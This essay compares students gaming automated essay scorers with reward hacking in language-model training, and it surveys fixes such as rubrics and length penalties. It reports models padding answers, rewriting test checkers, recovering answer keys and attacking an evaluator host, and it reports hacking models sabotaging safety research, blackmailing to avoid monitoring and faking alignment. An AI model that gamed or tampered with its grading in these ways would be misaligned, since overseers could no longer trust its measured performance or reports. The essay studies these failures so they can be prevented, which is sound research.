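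Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, extended this work to AI judges by searching for short phrases that raised a small judge's scores when added to a text. Adding four words raised the average overall score from 2.9 to 4.6 out of 5 for a set of dialogue responses, and from 3.7 to 4.7 for a set of summaries. Many of the phrases also worked on larger judges, including GPT-3.5, though less reliably when those judges scored overall quality. In other experiments, AI judges have also given high marks to fixed answers that ignore the question.

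The attacks were much weaker when the judge compared two texts instead of scoring one. The attacked text's average chance of being chosen rose from 50 percent to between 51 and 57 percent. Raina and colleagues suggest that a phrase that works against any competing text is harder to find than one that produces a high score by itself.

The attack raised the small judge's scores for how well a response continues a dialogue by 1.3 points out of 5, but it raised the chance of winning a comparison by only 4 percentage points. Differences in accuracy don't seem to explain this gap. Although the judge was often more accurate when it compared texts than when it scored them, its agreement with people on this quality was almost the same under both methods.

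All these judges are much weaker than current ones, so the experiment does not show how easy it would be to fool a judge from 2026. It also involved a deliberate search for weaknesses, whereas a policy can find some during ordinary training.

In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) trained language models to write summaries that an AI judge would prefer. During training, the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings fell from .84 to .61 with GPT-4 as the judge, and from .79 to .58 with Llama 3 70B. Part of the drop may only mean that the summaries became more alike in quality, but people also liked the models' output less as training went on. The models learned to write 40 percent more without adding information and to use more bullet points and headings, which reward models also tend to overvalue. They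 also added hedges such as "It's worth noting," although reward models often favor a confident tone.

### Rubrics as rewards

One response to these weaknesses, which became common in 2025 and 2026, is to replace the judge's overall score with a checklist written for the particular question. Suppose that someone asks whether to take antibiotics for a cold. The rubric might give 5 points for saying that antibiotics do not work against viruses, 3 for describing symptoms that call for a doctor, and 2 for using plain language. An AI judge decides whether the answer meets each item, and a formula turns its decisions into a reward:

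reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Each s is 1 if the answer meets the item and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is the item's point value. A plain answer that discusses viruses but doesn't mention symptoms scores 7/10, or 0.7.

Scoring each item separately has advantages over giving a single score. Bold type and extra paragraphs earn nothing unless they help to meet an item, and developers can see which items earned credit. Each decision is also easier than judging helpfulness as a whole. If the judge's mistakes on different items are unrelated, many cancel out, and with ten equally weighted items the standard deviation of the average error is about a third of that for a single item.

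A judge's mistakes do not cancel out across rubric items if they all go in the same direction. Suppose a rubric has ten equal items and the judge gives credit for a mere mention 70 percent of the time. An answer that covers six items properly and omits the other four gets 0.6. An answer that mentions all ten in a sentence each, without saying anything useful about them, gets 0.7 on average. A policy trained on this reward would learn to mention every item. The two sentences added to the choral speaking essay raised its mark for depth in much the same way.

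A rubric also gives no weight to anything its writer left out. The answer about antibiotics could recommend a dangerous dose of a painkiller and still get full marks, because no item covers painkillers.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found both excess and repetition with a similar reward. (This Alibaba group is not the one that wrote the survey of reward hacking.) They were training language models as graders that criticize two answers and choose the better one. People had written criticisms of many of the answers, and these served as a kind of checklist. At first Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for *recall*, the share of the human critic's points that it also made.

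If the human critic made three points, a model that makes four points and matches two of them has a recall of 0.67, while a model that makes thirty points and happens to include all three has a recall of 1. The model therefore learned to make too many criticisms. Its reward rose during training while its benchmark results got worse.

Wang and colleagues switched to a measure called F1, which also depends on *precision*, the share of the model's points that match the human critic's:

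F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The critique with thirty points now scores only 0.18, because its precision is 0.1. The one with four points has a precision of 0.5 and scores 0.57. But after longer training, the model began to repeat identical criticisms. This could raise precision, and therefore the score, if the program that compared the two critiques counted each copy of a matching point as another match. Wang and colleagues then had that program check for repetition first. The Utah students had used nearly the same trick when they copied one good paragraph four times.

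### Whether a more capable judge solves the problem

A more capable judge should be harder to satisfy with a mention or a stock phrase. Pan and colleagues found some support for this. GPT-4's marks were closer to the annotators' than GPT-3.5's were, and the annotators' marks for GPT-4's essays were rising in the later rounds. But GPT-4 also wrote the essays it judged, so its marks may have been closer partly because its essays were better. The experiment cannot separate the effect of better judging from that of better writing.

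Benchmarks test only the judges. Wang and colleagues measured how often judges choose the same answer as people, when guessing would match half the time. They used HelpSteer3, which covers many kinds of request, LitBench, which covers creative writing, and WPB, which covers people's more subjective preferences between pieces of writing.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | LitBench | WPB |
|---|---|---|---|
| A distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters | 64.0% | 58.2% | 58.4% |
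| GPT-4o | 79.0% | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5 | 82.5% | 76.2% | 59.4% |

More capable judges did much better on the first two benchmarks but hardly any better on the third, where no judge that Wang and colleagues tested scored above 64 percent. People disagree about writing, so even a perfect judge would fall short of 100 percent. Still, a model that is better at judging answers in general may be little better at judging writing when quality is a matter of taste.

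A judge can also choose the right answer for the wrong reason. In one example, a model compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution, called both factually correct, and chose the one with the better structure. The human critic had chosen the same answer because the other contained historical errors. A policy could exploit this judge by putting false claims into a well-structured answer.

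Even capable judges often chose the right answer but gave flawed criticisms. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right answer, its criticisms were flawed 26 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 percent for a specialized judge with 7 billion parameters. Criticisms counted as flawed if they did not sufficiently match the human critic's main points, even if they raised a sound objection that the human had missed, so the true rates may be lower. But the same models almost never reached a correct answer to a mathematics problem by invalid reasoning, probably because guessing a number is much harder than guessing which of two answers is better.

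Graders that give better reasons do seem to provide better rewards. Wang and colleagues trained one policy with a grader that had learned from human criticisms as well as choices, and another with a grader that had learned only from choices. The first policy won 52 percent of comparisons with the second and lost 39 percent, and it wrote shorter answers. The judges were four newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. The first policy came out ahead with all four, but the size of its lead varied widely, from 23 percentage points with Gemini 3 Pro to less than 6 with two of the others.

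Akter and colleagues found that gaming was a substantial problem for both judges they studied. Policies gamed GPT-4 in about 19 percent of cases and Llama 3 70B in about 17 percent. The rate was higher for GPT-4, the more capable judge, on all four tasks, but this is weak evidence that GPT-4 is easier to game. If each judge accounted for half of the 1,200 cases that people checked, the difference of two percentage points is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Hardening the judge against gaming reduced the rate from 19.2 to 12.4 percent, a worthwhile improvement that still left most of the gaming in place.

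Whether a policy can game its judge depends on the ability of both. If a developer improves only the judge, tricks that used to work should stop working. But developers often improve both, and a more capable policy can write a more convincing imitation of a good answer, which may mislead human raters too. It may also be better at working out what its judge rewards. The fine-tuned o3 model did this when it favored its grader's preferences.

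## How a trained model differs from a student

A student who pads an essay usually knows she is padding, and she could have spent the time learning to write better. A model in training doesn't decide beforehand to pad its answers. The reward changes the model itself, so whatever scored well becomes more likely in later answers. Many remedies from educational testing work by changing what students choose to do, so they may fail with a model that doesn't choose.

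### When studying is the best strategy

Economists have long studied how people respond to being paid for a measured result. Many contracts specify a fixed wage, and Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* that this can make sense even when the employer has good measures of output and employees respond strongly to bonuses. A job usually includes several tasks, and a bonus for the one that is easiest to measure draws effort away from the others. If a school paid teachers by their students' essay scores, for example, the teachers might spend less time on reading.

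A fixed wage works only if employees will do a reasonable job without a bonus. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) doesn't assume this. In its model, a person divides a limited amount of effort among several actions, each of which raises one or more features, such as a test score. The evaluator sees only the features and combines them into a grade. Kleinberg and Raghavan study when a grading rule can make real improvement the person's best strategy.

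Suppose a student has ten hours to prepare for an essay that software will mark. Each hour of writing practice adds 2 points to the score, and each hour of memorizing rare words and stock phrases adds 3. If the score is the whole grade, the student does better by memorizing, which adds 30 points instead of 20. Now suppose the teacher also discusses the essay with the student and gives a second mark. Each hour of practice also adds 2 points to this mark, but memorizing adds nothing.

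| Weight on the essay score | Grade after 10 hours of practice | Grade after 10 hours of memorizing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 30 |
| 80% | 20 | 24 |
| 60% | 20 | 18 |
| 50% | 20 | 15 |

Practice becomes a better strategy than gaming the software once the essay score counts for less than two thirds of the grade. The software is as easy to game as before, but an hour of practice now earns points on both the essay score and the rest of the grade.

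This can work even if the student can game both marks. In an example by Kleinberg and Raghavan, an hour of studying adds 2 points to a test and 2 to the homework, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to only one. If the test and homework count equally, studying adds 2 points an hour to the grade and cheating only 1.5. But if cheating added 5 points an hour, no weights would make studying the better choice. The student could replace each hour of studying with 24 minutes of cheating on the test and 24 minutes of copying homework, get the same marks, and have 12 minutes left.

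Kleinberg and Raghavan consider only rules under which a higher feature score never lowers the grade. They prove that if any such rule makes studying the best strategy, some weighted sum does too. So using a weighted average is not in itself a handicap for E-rater. Whether suitable weights exist depends on how much each action raises each feature score.

### Which assumptions fail in training

Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the student compares all possible strategies and finds the best one. Real students often know too little to do this. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the theory to people who don't fully understand the scoring rule or how the features affect one another. But even a student like this can adopt a trick as soon as she hears of it, whereas reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the policy has produced.

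For example, suppose that 99 of every 100 answers from a policy are honest attempts at a programming problem, and 20 percent of those attempts pass the tests. The remaining answer uses a trick that always passes. If each update multiplies the odds of the trick by e raised to the difference in average reward (e^0.8, or about 2.2), the policy will use the trick in 55 percent of its answers after six updates and in 97 percent after ten. But if the trick had started at one answer in a million, a run of 100 updates with 1,000 answers each would have about a 10 percent chance of producing it at least once. And if the policy had first learned to solve every problem honestly, the trick would earn no more reward than an honest answer.

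Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found in *Countdown-Code* that a model's starting point also matters in practice. They gave models two files, one with an arithmetic puzzle and one with a program that checked the solution. The models could edit both files, so they could pass the check without solving the puzzle. Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzle.

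Khalifa and colleagues then trained the models that had not cheated to imitate 15,599 solutions by o4-mini, an OpenAI model. All of the solutions had passed the check, a common filter for training data, but about 1.2 percent had passed by cheating. Several of the models then learned to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. One, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, ended up cheating on 96 percent of the puzzles. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters still didn't learn to cheat, so earlier exposure is not the only factor.

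The assumption of limited effort also fails for a trained model. In the example with the essay and the discussion, practice is the better choice because memorizing takes time away from it. At equal weights, memorizing still adds 1.5 points an hour, so a student with unlimited time would do both. A policy does not spend hours on either. If padding raises the reward without interfering with anything else that raises it, training will favor answers that are both better and padded. Balancing the weights can therefore remove a student's reason to game the score, but it may only reduce how much a policy gains from doing so.

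The KL penalty is the closest thing to a limit on effort, but it penalizes answers the starting model would be unlikely to give, however easy or difficult they are. Exaggerating a bad habit that the starting model already has therefore adds very little to the penalty.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument carries over better. A reward that is the same for every answer is the equivalent of a fixed wage, and it would leave the policy identical to the starting model. That model can already write reasonable answers, much as an employee may do reasonable work without a bonus. A stronger KL penalty is like a smaller bonus. So if the reward measures only part of what developers want, they have the same reason as the employer to make that reward count for less.

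Finally, the teacher in the theory knows how each action affects each feature, but developers of reward models don't, as the high scores for gibberish showed. They cannot calculate weights that would make good writing the best strategy without knowing what else raises the score.

### Gaming without knowing it

A policy can game a grader without having any idea of one. Rogero describes an image model that had learned to detect pneumonia partly by recognizing which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more cases. It did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Nothing suggests that the model represented this as a trick, and a policy may learn to pad its answers in the same way.

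Some recent models do seem to reason about how they will be evaluated. Rogero's *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that newer models often do this, whereas older systems usually found hacks by accident. It cites a benchmark in which 72 percent of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. In one excerpt from training at OpenAI, a model concluded "Let's hack" after considering skipping the work when a test's input was empty.

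Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, looked for signs of this inside a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. They used 103 attempts at programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, 42 of which ended in a successful hack. They compared the model's internal activity in passages where it was hacking with passages where it declined to. The difference gave them a direction in that activity, and the words most closely associated with it included "trick" and "disguise." Suppressing activity along this direction reduced hacking without a large loss of ability, so the direction probably influences the model's behavior and doesn't only reflect the topic of the passage. But this model had reasoned at length about wrong tests, and a model that merely writes longer answers might have no such representation.

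Even a model that can recognize hacking may ignore an instruction to avoid it. Rogero reproduces results from METR in which a model hacked in 80 percent of attempts under the original prompt. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80 percent, and "Please do not reward hack" reduced it to 70 percent. Asking the model to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended raised it to 95 percent. Small differences may be due to chance, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the hacking. Students also ignore rules, but they may face a penalty afterwards.

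### What gaming does to the learner

A student who spends time learning tricks has less time to practice writing, but learning to pad an essay presumably doesn't make her forget how to write a short one. A trained model may lose abilities it had before. In the experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, models solved fewer puzzles correctly as they learned to cheat, and some switched from correct solutions to cheating. The cheating also spread to ordinary programming benchmarks that weren't part of the training.

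A more serious concern is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reported this after training models on examples of an assistant gaming harmless tasks. Some models became more broadly misaligned, while others learned to hack rewards without changing much otherwise. The models were imitating supplied examples, so the result does not show what happens when a model finds a hack itself through reinforcement learning.

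Anthropic's 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues) addressed that question. The researchers told models about certain hacks, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents added to the training data. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training, where those hacks worked. The models that learned to hack also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users, and pretended to be aligned while reasoning about harmful goals. According to Rogero, further training on human feedback removed the bad behavior from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

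Other researchers could not repeat the study exactly, because Anthropic has not published its models or training tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried a similar procedure on four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. When the prompt described the hacks and asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to use them under most training settings, but broader misalignment was inconsistent. In one of the worst cases, a model with 7 billion parameters misbehaved in 12.8 percent of trials, averaged over six tests. Most of this came from a single test, in which it framed a colleague to advance its own position 65 percent of the time. It averaged about 2.4 percent on the other five tests.

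*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3 70B. Jose and Stastny trained the model on 103 programming problems with wrong tests and told it about two ways to get past the tests. The models that learned to hack scored higher than those that did not on a combined measure of misalignment, which included a scenario where the model could use blackmail to avoid being monitored. Control copies trained on a version of the problems with the loopholes closed did not become more misaligned, so reinforcement learning by itself was not the cause. The study covered only one model and one set of problems, though, and an AI judge scored every part of the measure.

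Learning to hack can therefore lead to broader misalignment, but how often seems to depend on the model and its training. Nobody seems to have tested whether students who learn to game an essay scorer become less honest in other parts of their lives. Such a study would have to teach the tricks to randomly chosen students and compare their later conduct with that of other students.

### Telling the model that the hack is permitted

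One remedy in Anthropic's study, called *inoculation prompting*, was to tell the models during training that hacking was acceptable. The models still learned to hack, but the broader misalignment largely disappeared. This worked more reliably than the study's other remedies.

Jose and Stastny confirmed the effect. In one prompt, they told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." Models trained with such prompts hacked, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to hack.

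One explanation, from Rogero, is that the permission turns hacking into a way of following instructions, so rewarding it does not also reward disobedience. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) suggests that the prompt already makes the model more likely to show the unwanted behavior, so training has less to change. The two explanations are compatible, and either would fit the finding that only prompts with an appropriate meaning work.

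Perelman's students wrote BABEL openly to expose a weakness in essay scorers, which probably didn't teach them to be dishonest. A student who secretly used the same tricks in an exam might come to see herself as dishonest. This rough parallel may make the result seem less strange, though it doesn't explain what happens in a language model.

Permission seems to work only if the model gets it while learning to hack. Jose and Stastny also trained models beforehand on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The models then spoke favorably of hacking, even when challenged. But after learning to hack without a permission prompt, they scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking models that had not seen the documents. Their stated opinion of hacking was therefore a poor guide to how hacking would change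 them. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between hacking and misalignment instead of breaking it.

Not every replication found a benefit from permission. In the tests at the UK AI Security Institute, a prompt that encouraged hacking led to the most misalignment on average. But Golechha and colleagues note that the low rates and wide error bars make this comparison hard to interpret.

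Permission may also hide misalignment instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly under a prompt that asked for wrong answers to trivia and helpful answers to everything else. Under the same prompt, the trained model gave misaligned answers to 11.6 percent of unrelated questions if it had learned from its own wrong answers, and to 21.6 percent if it had learned from another model's. They observed no misalignment in the model trained on its own answers when the prompt was similar but harmless, or had the opposite meaning. They also trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code for users who said they needed it for teaching. This model seemed aligned on ordinary questions, but it gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time when the question came with a similar teaching purpose.

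These experiments used imitation, so reinforcement learning might leave behind either more or less misalignment. They still show that a test with ordinary questions can miss it. Developers would also have to test the model with prompts that resemble those it saw in training.

### Acting on the grading process

A student taking an exam can usually change only her essay, but a language model that can run programs may also be able to change the test, the scoring program or the record of the result. NIST, the American standards institute, describes cases from 2025 in which models modified scoring code or found the answers an evaluation would check against. In 2026, according to Rogero, Anthropic documented 18 attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 to recover a benchmark's answer key, and two succeeded.

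The models in the puzzle experiment cheated in two ways. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target number to match an expression it could calculate. The 7-billion-parameter model, which had first imitated o4-mini, rewrote the checking program so that it always reported success. The first method is like a student replacing an essay question with an easier one, and the second is like a student filling in their own mark.

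In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks. According to an investigation METR published in August, the agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how an evaluation would score them.

Padding and tampering need different fixes. A better measure of writing quality would reduce the reward for padding, but it would not help if the policy could overwrite the score. A policy that only returns text to a separate reward model has no scoring files to edit, so it is much more like the student, and the comparison with essay scoring is most useful in that case.

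### Whether the likeness is superficial

Students game a scorer because they want a good mark and think the trick is worth the effort. Training adjusts a model until its answers score highly, whether or not the model has that aim. This difference is a serious objection to comparing the two. If padding has such different causes in students and models, developers may learn very little from a remedy that worked in schools. Calling both "gaming" could also lead readers to assume a motive that the model doesn't have.

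Essay scorer gaming and reward hacking both exploit a fault in the grader. An essay scorer that gives extra marks for repeated paragraphs will give them to a student or a language model. E-rater overrated the first version of Llama, which had nothing to gain from a high score. NIST similarly holds that an evaluation's measurement loses its validity when a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model intended. Wang and colleagues also argue that reward hacking in large models is more than a collection of local programming errors.

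This answers the objection when the goal is to find faults in graders. A researcher can test whether padding a text raises its score without knowing who might exploit that fault or why. But the writer or the training method determines which high-scoring texts actually appear. The reply also gives little reason to expect that remedies relying on a student's limited time or fear of being caught will work on a model. Remedies that change which texts earn a high score are the most likely to carry over.

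## Changing the score so that gaming pays less

The most direct repair is to change how the grader calculates the score so that a trick no longer raises it. Testing organizations have dropped features, changed weights and added new measures. Developers of reward models have tried similar changes and a few with no close equivalent in testing. These repairs often reduce the bias they target but are less certain to improve the writing, because the writer or the policy may turn to something else the grader overvalues.

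### Taking length out of the score

Several of ETS's revisions to e-rater reduced its direct dependence on length, and the ten-feature version described in 2006 has no word count feature. But scores can still correlate with length through features such as organization and development. In the NAEP study, one committee of experts cut the weight on word count to 2 percent, and the scores still correlated more strongly with length than the human rater's marks did.

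A developer can't delete length from a neural grader's list of features, because it has no such list. A 2024 method called ODIN instead trains a reward model with two outputs, one that absorbs the effect of length and one that should reflect only quality, and then trains the policy on the quality output alone. Lamparth and colleagues review the evidence for ODIN, which is mixed. In the original tests, the quality output hardly correlated with length, and the resulting policies scored better than ordinary ones at the same answer length. In a later test on the WebGPT data, the ODIN policy won 28 percent of comparisons with an ordinary policy and lost 31 percent. Another attempt also went badly, but its ODIN policy ended up worse than the model it started from, so the training run itself may have failed.

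WebGPT may be an especially hard case. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data for length, their reward model did barely better than guessing, so a quality output may have little to learn from the data. In the WebGPT test, a version that adds the length output back, with a weight that depends on the prompt, did better. Its policy beat the ordinary one by 37 percent to 28. This makes sense if only some questions call for a long answer.

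Developers can also leave the reward alone and correct the evaluation. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The *length-controlled win rate* estimates how often the model would have won if both answers had been equally long. Chodorow and Burstein similarly controlled for length when they compared the essay scores of different language groups. The adjusted win rate helps developers notice when a policy has improved only by writing more, but it does not stop the policy from doing so. Lamparth and colleagues add that the adjusted rate can still change when only the length of the answers changes.

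A developer can also correct the scores of a finished reward model by fitting a curve to the scores of many answers as a function of length, then subtracting the curve's value from each score. Lamparth and colleagues tried a published version of this correction on five reward models. Across all answers to the AlpacaEval prompts, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from .32 to .04.

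But a policy in training learns from differences among answers to the same prompt. When Lamparth and colleagues compared answers only within each prompt, all four newer reward models favored shorter answers after the correction, and three depended on length more strongly than before. Suppose, for example, that 100 extra words go with one extra point across all answers, mostly because prompts that need long answers also tend to get high rewards. Among answers to the same prompt, 100 extra words add only 0.3 points. Subtracting one point for every 100 words removes the overall correlation but leaves a penalty of 0.7 points per 100 words within each prompt.

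The corrected reward models were then used to choose the best of 64 answers to each prompt. Their choices won 48 to 51 percent of length-controlled comparisons with the uncorrected models' choices. With one reward model, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 71.5 to 67.9 percent. The correction by Zheng and colleagues, in contrast, made a reward model's choices both shorter and more accurate.

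### Penalizing length during training

The simplest way to discourage long answers is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for every token. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, argue that this creates a shortcut, because a policy can raise its reward by writing less, without writing a good answer. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1 and the penalty is 0.08 per 100 tokens. A good 1,000-token answer would drop from 0.8 to 0, while a poor 100-token answer would drop only from 0.2 to 0.12, so training would favor the poor one.

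Their alternative, *group relative reward rescaling*, multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on length:

new reward = reward × 1 / (1 + α × length / average length)

The average covers the group of answers the policy has just written to the same prompt, so a difficult question gets a larger length allowance. With α at 0.33, the value Li and colleagues chose, the good answer in the example now gets 0.50 and the poor one 0.19. An answer with a reward of 0 stays at 0 however short it is. An answer twice as long as the average needs a reward about 25 percent higher to match one of average length.

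Multiplying a reward makes sense only if zero has a fixed meaning, which it doesn't in an ordinary reward model. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the reward of a reference answer to the same prompt and use the sigmoid function to convert the difference to a number between 0 and 1. They trained two Qwen3 models for conversation with this method. The table shows the models' scores on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark with an AI judge, and their average answer lengths in tokens.

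| | Qwen3-4B: score | Qwen3-4B: length | Qwen3-8B: score | Qwen3-8B: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 77.2 | 1,171 |
| Ordinary training | 85.8 | 2,374 | 90.6 | 2,343 |
| Training with rescaled rewards | 85.9 | 1,377 | 92.8 | 1,178 |

Ordinary training doubled the length of the larger model's answers. Training with rescaled rewards barely changed their length and produced a slightly higher score. Most of the improvement from ordinary training therefore did not depend on the extra length.

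On AlpacaEval, ordinary training lowered the smaller model's score from 40.1 to 33.9, while training with rescaled rewards raised it to 44.1. Li and colleagues' citation suggests that they used the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, which would explain why the two benchmarks gave conflicting results for ordinary training. Rescaling also worked when the reward came from an automatic check. After training with rescaled rewards, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 60.1 percent of a set of competition problems using an average of 7,923 tokens, compared with 57.1 percent and 11,079 tokens after ordinary training.

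These are the strongest results of any fix for length bias discussed here. But the main results cover only benchmark scores and length, so they don't show whether the shorter answers were more sycophantic or overconfident.

### Removing a bias from inside a reward model

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, edit the reward model itself, without retraining it. A reward model turns a prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, h, and calculates the reward from that list. To find the part of h that represents length, Fein and colleagues take the average h for long correct answers, subtract the average for short correct answers to the same questions, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p. They then remove whatever part of h lies along p:

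new h = h − (p · h) p

The reward model calculates the reward from the new h. The method needs only a small set of contrasting examples and can remove several directions at once.

To test it, they wrote three kinds of answer to school mathematics problems: a short correct one (171 words on average), a wrong one (184 words), and a wordy version of the correct one (477 words). An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is short or wordy. An older reward model preferred correct answers much more often when they were wordy. Several newer ones did the opposite, sometimes preferring a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one. Their developers had selected training data to eliminate the preference for long answers and had apparently overcorrected. Removing the length direction reduced both kinds of error without making the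 reward models less accurate on the short answers.

The method also reduced a bias against uncertainty. All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested scored a plainly stated wrong answer higher than the same answer introduced by "I'm not entirely sure." When the correct answer contained such a hedge, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent. After the method was applied, the models scored hedged answers higher on questions they had got wrong and direct answers higher on questions they had got right. The method also reduced bias toward answers in certain positions, such as the first option in a multiple-choice question.

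Sycophancy persisted, as did a tendency to favor or penalize the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models represent these biases in a way that depends on context and overlaps with real signs of quality, so no single direction captures them. This seems plausible for sycophancy, because a reward model would have to reward agreement with the user only when the user is right.

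Lamparth and colleagues, who include Fein, later tested whether removing the length direction from reward models helped them choose better among 64 answers. The answers chosen by four of the five edited models won 51.5 to 54.4 percent of length-controlled comparisons against those chosen by the unedited versions. The fifth model's answers won only 46.2 percent. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.8 to 36.4 percent with the oldest reward model and changed by at most 0.2 points with the others. The edit therefore seems to help a little in most cases, but a developer cannot assume that it will help a particular reward model.

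### Training on examples that separate quality from appearance

Developers of essay scorers can add a feature that more closely reflects the writing skill being tested, instead of removing a bad one. E-rater compares an essay's vocabulary with the vocabulary of other essays on the same question, which should make memorized all-purpose text less useful. But a new feature is still an indirect measure, and the transition words in BABEL's essays could satisfy part of ETS's measure of coherence.

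Developers of reward models can add comparisons in which the worse answer has more of a surface feature, such as length or formatting. One such method, published in 2025, adds comparisons that include answers written for other prompts. If a polished answer to the wrong question must be ranked below a plain answer to the right one, length and formatting no longer predict the choice. Lamparth and colleagues report that this raised a policy's length-controlled win rate from 33.5 to 52.5 percent and made its answers shorter. However, the reward model's accuracy on the reasoning part of a benchmark fell from 94.6 to 90.6 percent. Another method adds altered versions of existing comparisons to separate length from content, and it raised a smaller model's win rate from 19 to 37 percent. Each result comes from a single type of policy, and neither includes an estimate of variation between runs.

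The benefits of such training do not always show up in ranking accuracy. In one experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, training a reward model on contrasting instructions changed its accuracy by no more than one percentage point, but people found the resulting policy useful 57.8 percent of the time, compared with 50.9 percent for the ordinary policy.

*Adversarial training* goes further by searching for bad text that the current grader overrates and adding it to the training data as a rejected answer. This should work well against known tricks, and hardening the AI judge did reduce gaming in the study by Akter and colleagues. But this method addresses only errors that somebody has found. After retraining, the grader will have different errors, so developers have to repeat the search.

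### Staying close to the starting model

The KL penalty outweighs the reward from exploiting some of the reward model's errors, but it doesn't make the reward model more accurate. Testing has no close equivalent, because an examiner cannot calculate how likely a student would have been to write a given essay before preparing for the exam.

The penalty works best against text that the starting model would almost never write, such as the gibberish that beat GPT-5's answers. It penalizes padding much less because the starting model already pads some of its answers. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted much like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved from the starting model but did not improve quality at a given KL divergence.

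A large enough error can outweigh the penalty even if the starting model rarely writes the text. Suppose that the starting model writes some worthless answer once in a million times, and that the reward model overrates it by 1,000 points. A policy that writes it 1 percent of the time gains about 10 points on average, but its KL divergence is only about 0.08, so even with β at 1 the penalty is less than a tenth of a point. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 paper, *Catastrophic Goodhart*, which shows that KL penalties can fail when the reward model's errors have heavy tails.

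The penalty also makes other repairs harder to evaluate. A repair that halves the differences between rewards has the same effect as doubling β, so the policy's answers may improve only because the penalty has become stronger relative to the rewards. Developers cannot detect this from ranking accuracy, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend that they report the spread of the rewards before and after a repair.

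### Combining several reward models

Averaging several reward models, called an *ensemble*, should cancel errors that they do not share. If k reward models are equally accurate and their errors correlate at ρ, the share of the error variance that remains is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

Averaging five reward models with uncorrelated errors leaves 20 percent of a single model's error variance. If the errors correlate at .6, averaging five leaves 68 percent, and adding more models can't reduce it below 60 percent.

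*Helping or Herding?*, a 2023 paper by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, tested ensembles of reward models. According to Lamparth and colleagues, an AI judge rated answers chosen by an ensemble significantly better than answers chosen by a single reward model. But hacks that worked on every model in the ensemble, such as writing longer summaries, persisted.

Of the five newer reward models that Fein and colleagues studied, one favored wordy answers and several penalized them, so averaging the scores in an ensemble might cancel part of the length bias. All five scored confident wrong answers higher than hedged ones, and averaging cannot cancel an error that every model makes in the same direction. A more varied ensemble might help, but reward models trained on similar human choices are likely to share the biases in those choices.

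### When one bias replaces another

Lamparth and colleagues gave a name to a failure that can affect many of these repairs. *Reward bias substitution* occurs when a developer removes one bias from the reward and the policy exploits another instead. They demonstrated it with a simple length penalty:

new reward = reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with three values of λ, repeating each run four times with different random seeds. At λ = 8, an answer of 200 tokens loses 16 points. They used the same reward model as Li and colleagues. After training, they tested the policies on multiple-choice questions and on open trivia questions, where the policy also had to state how likely its answer was to be correct.

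| | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

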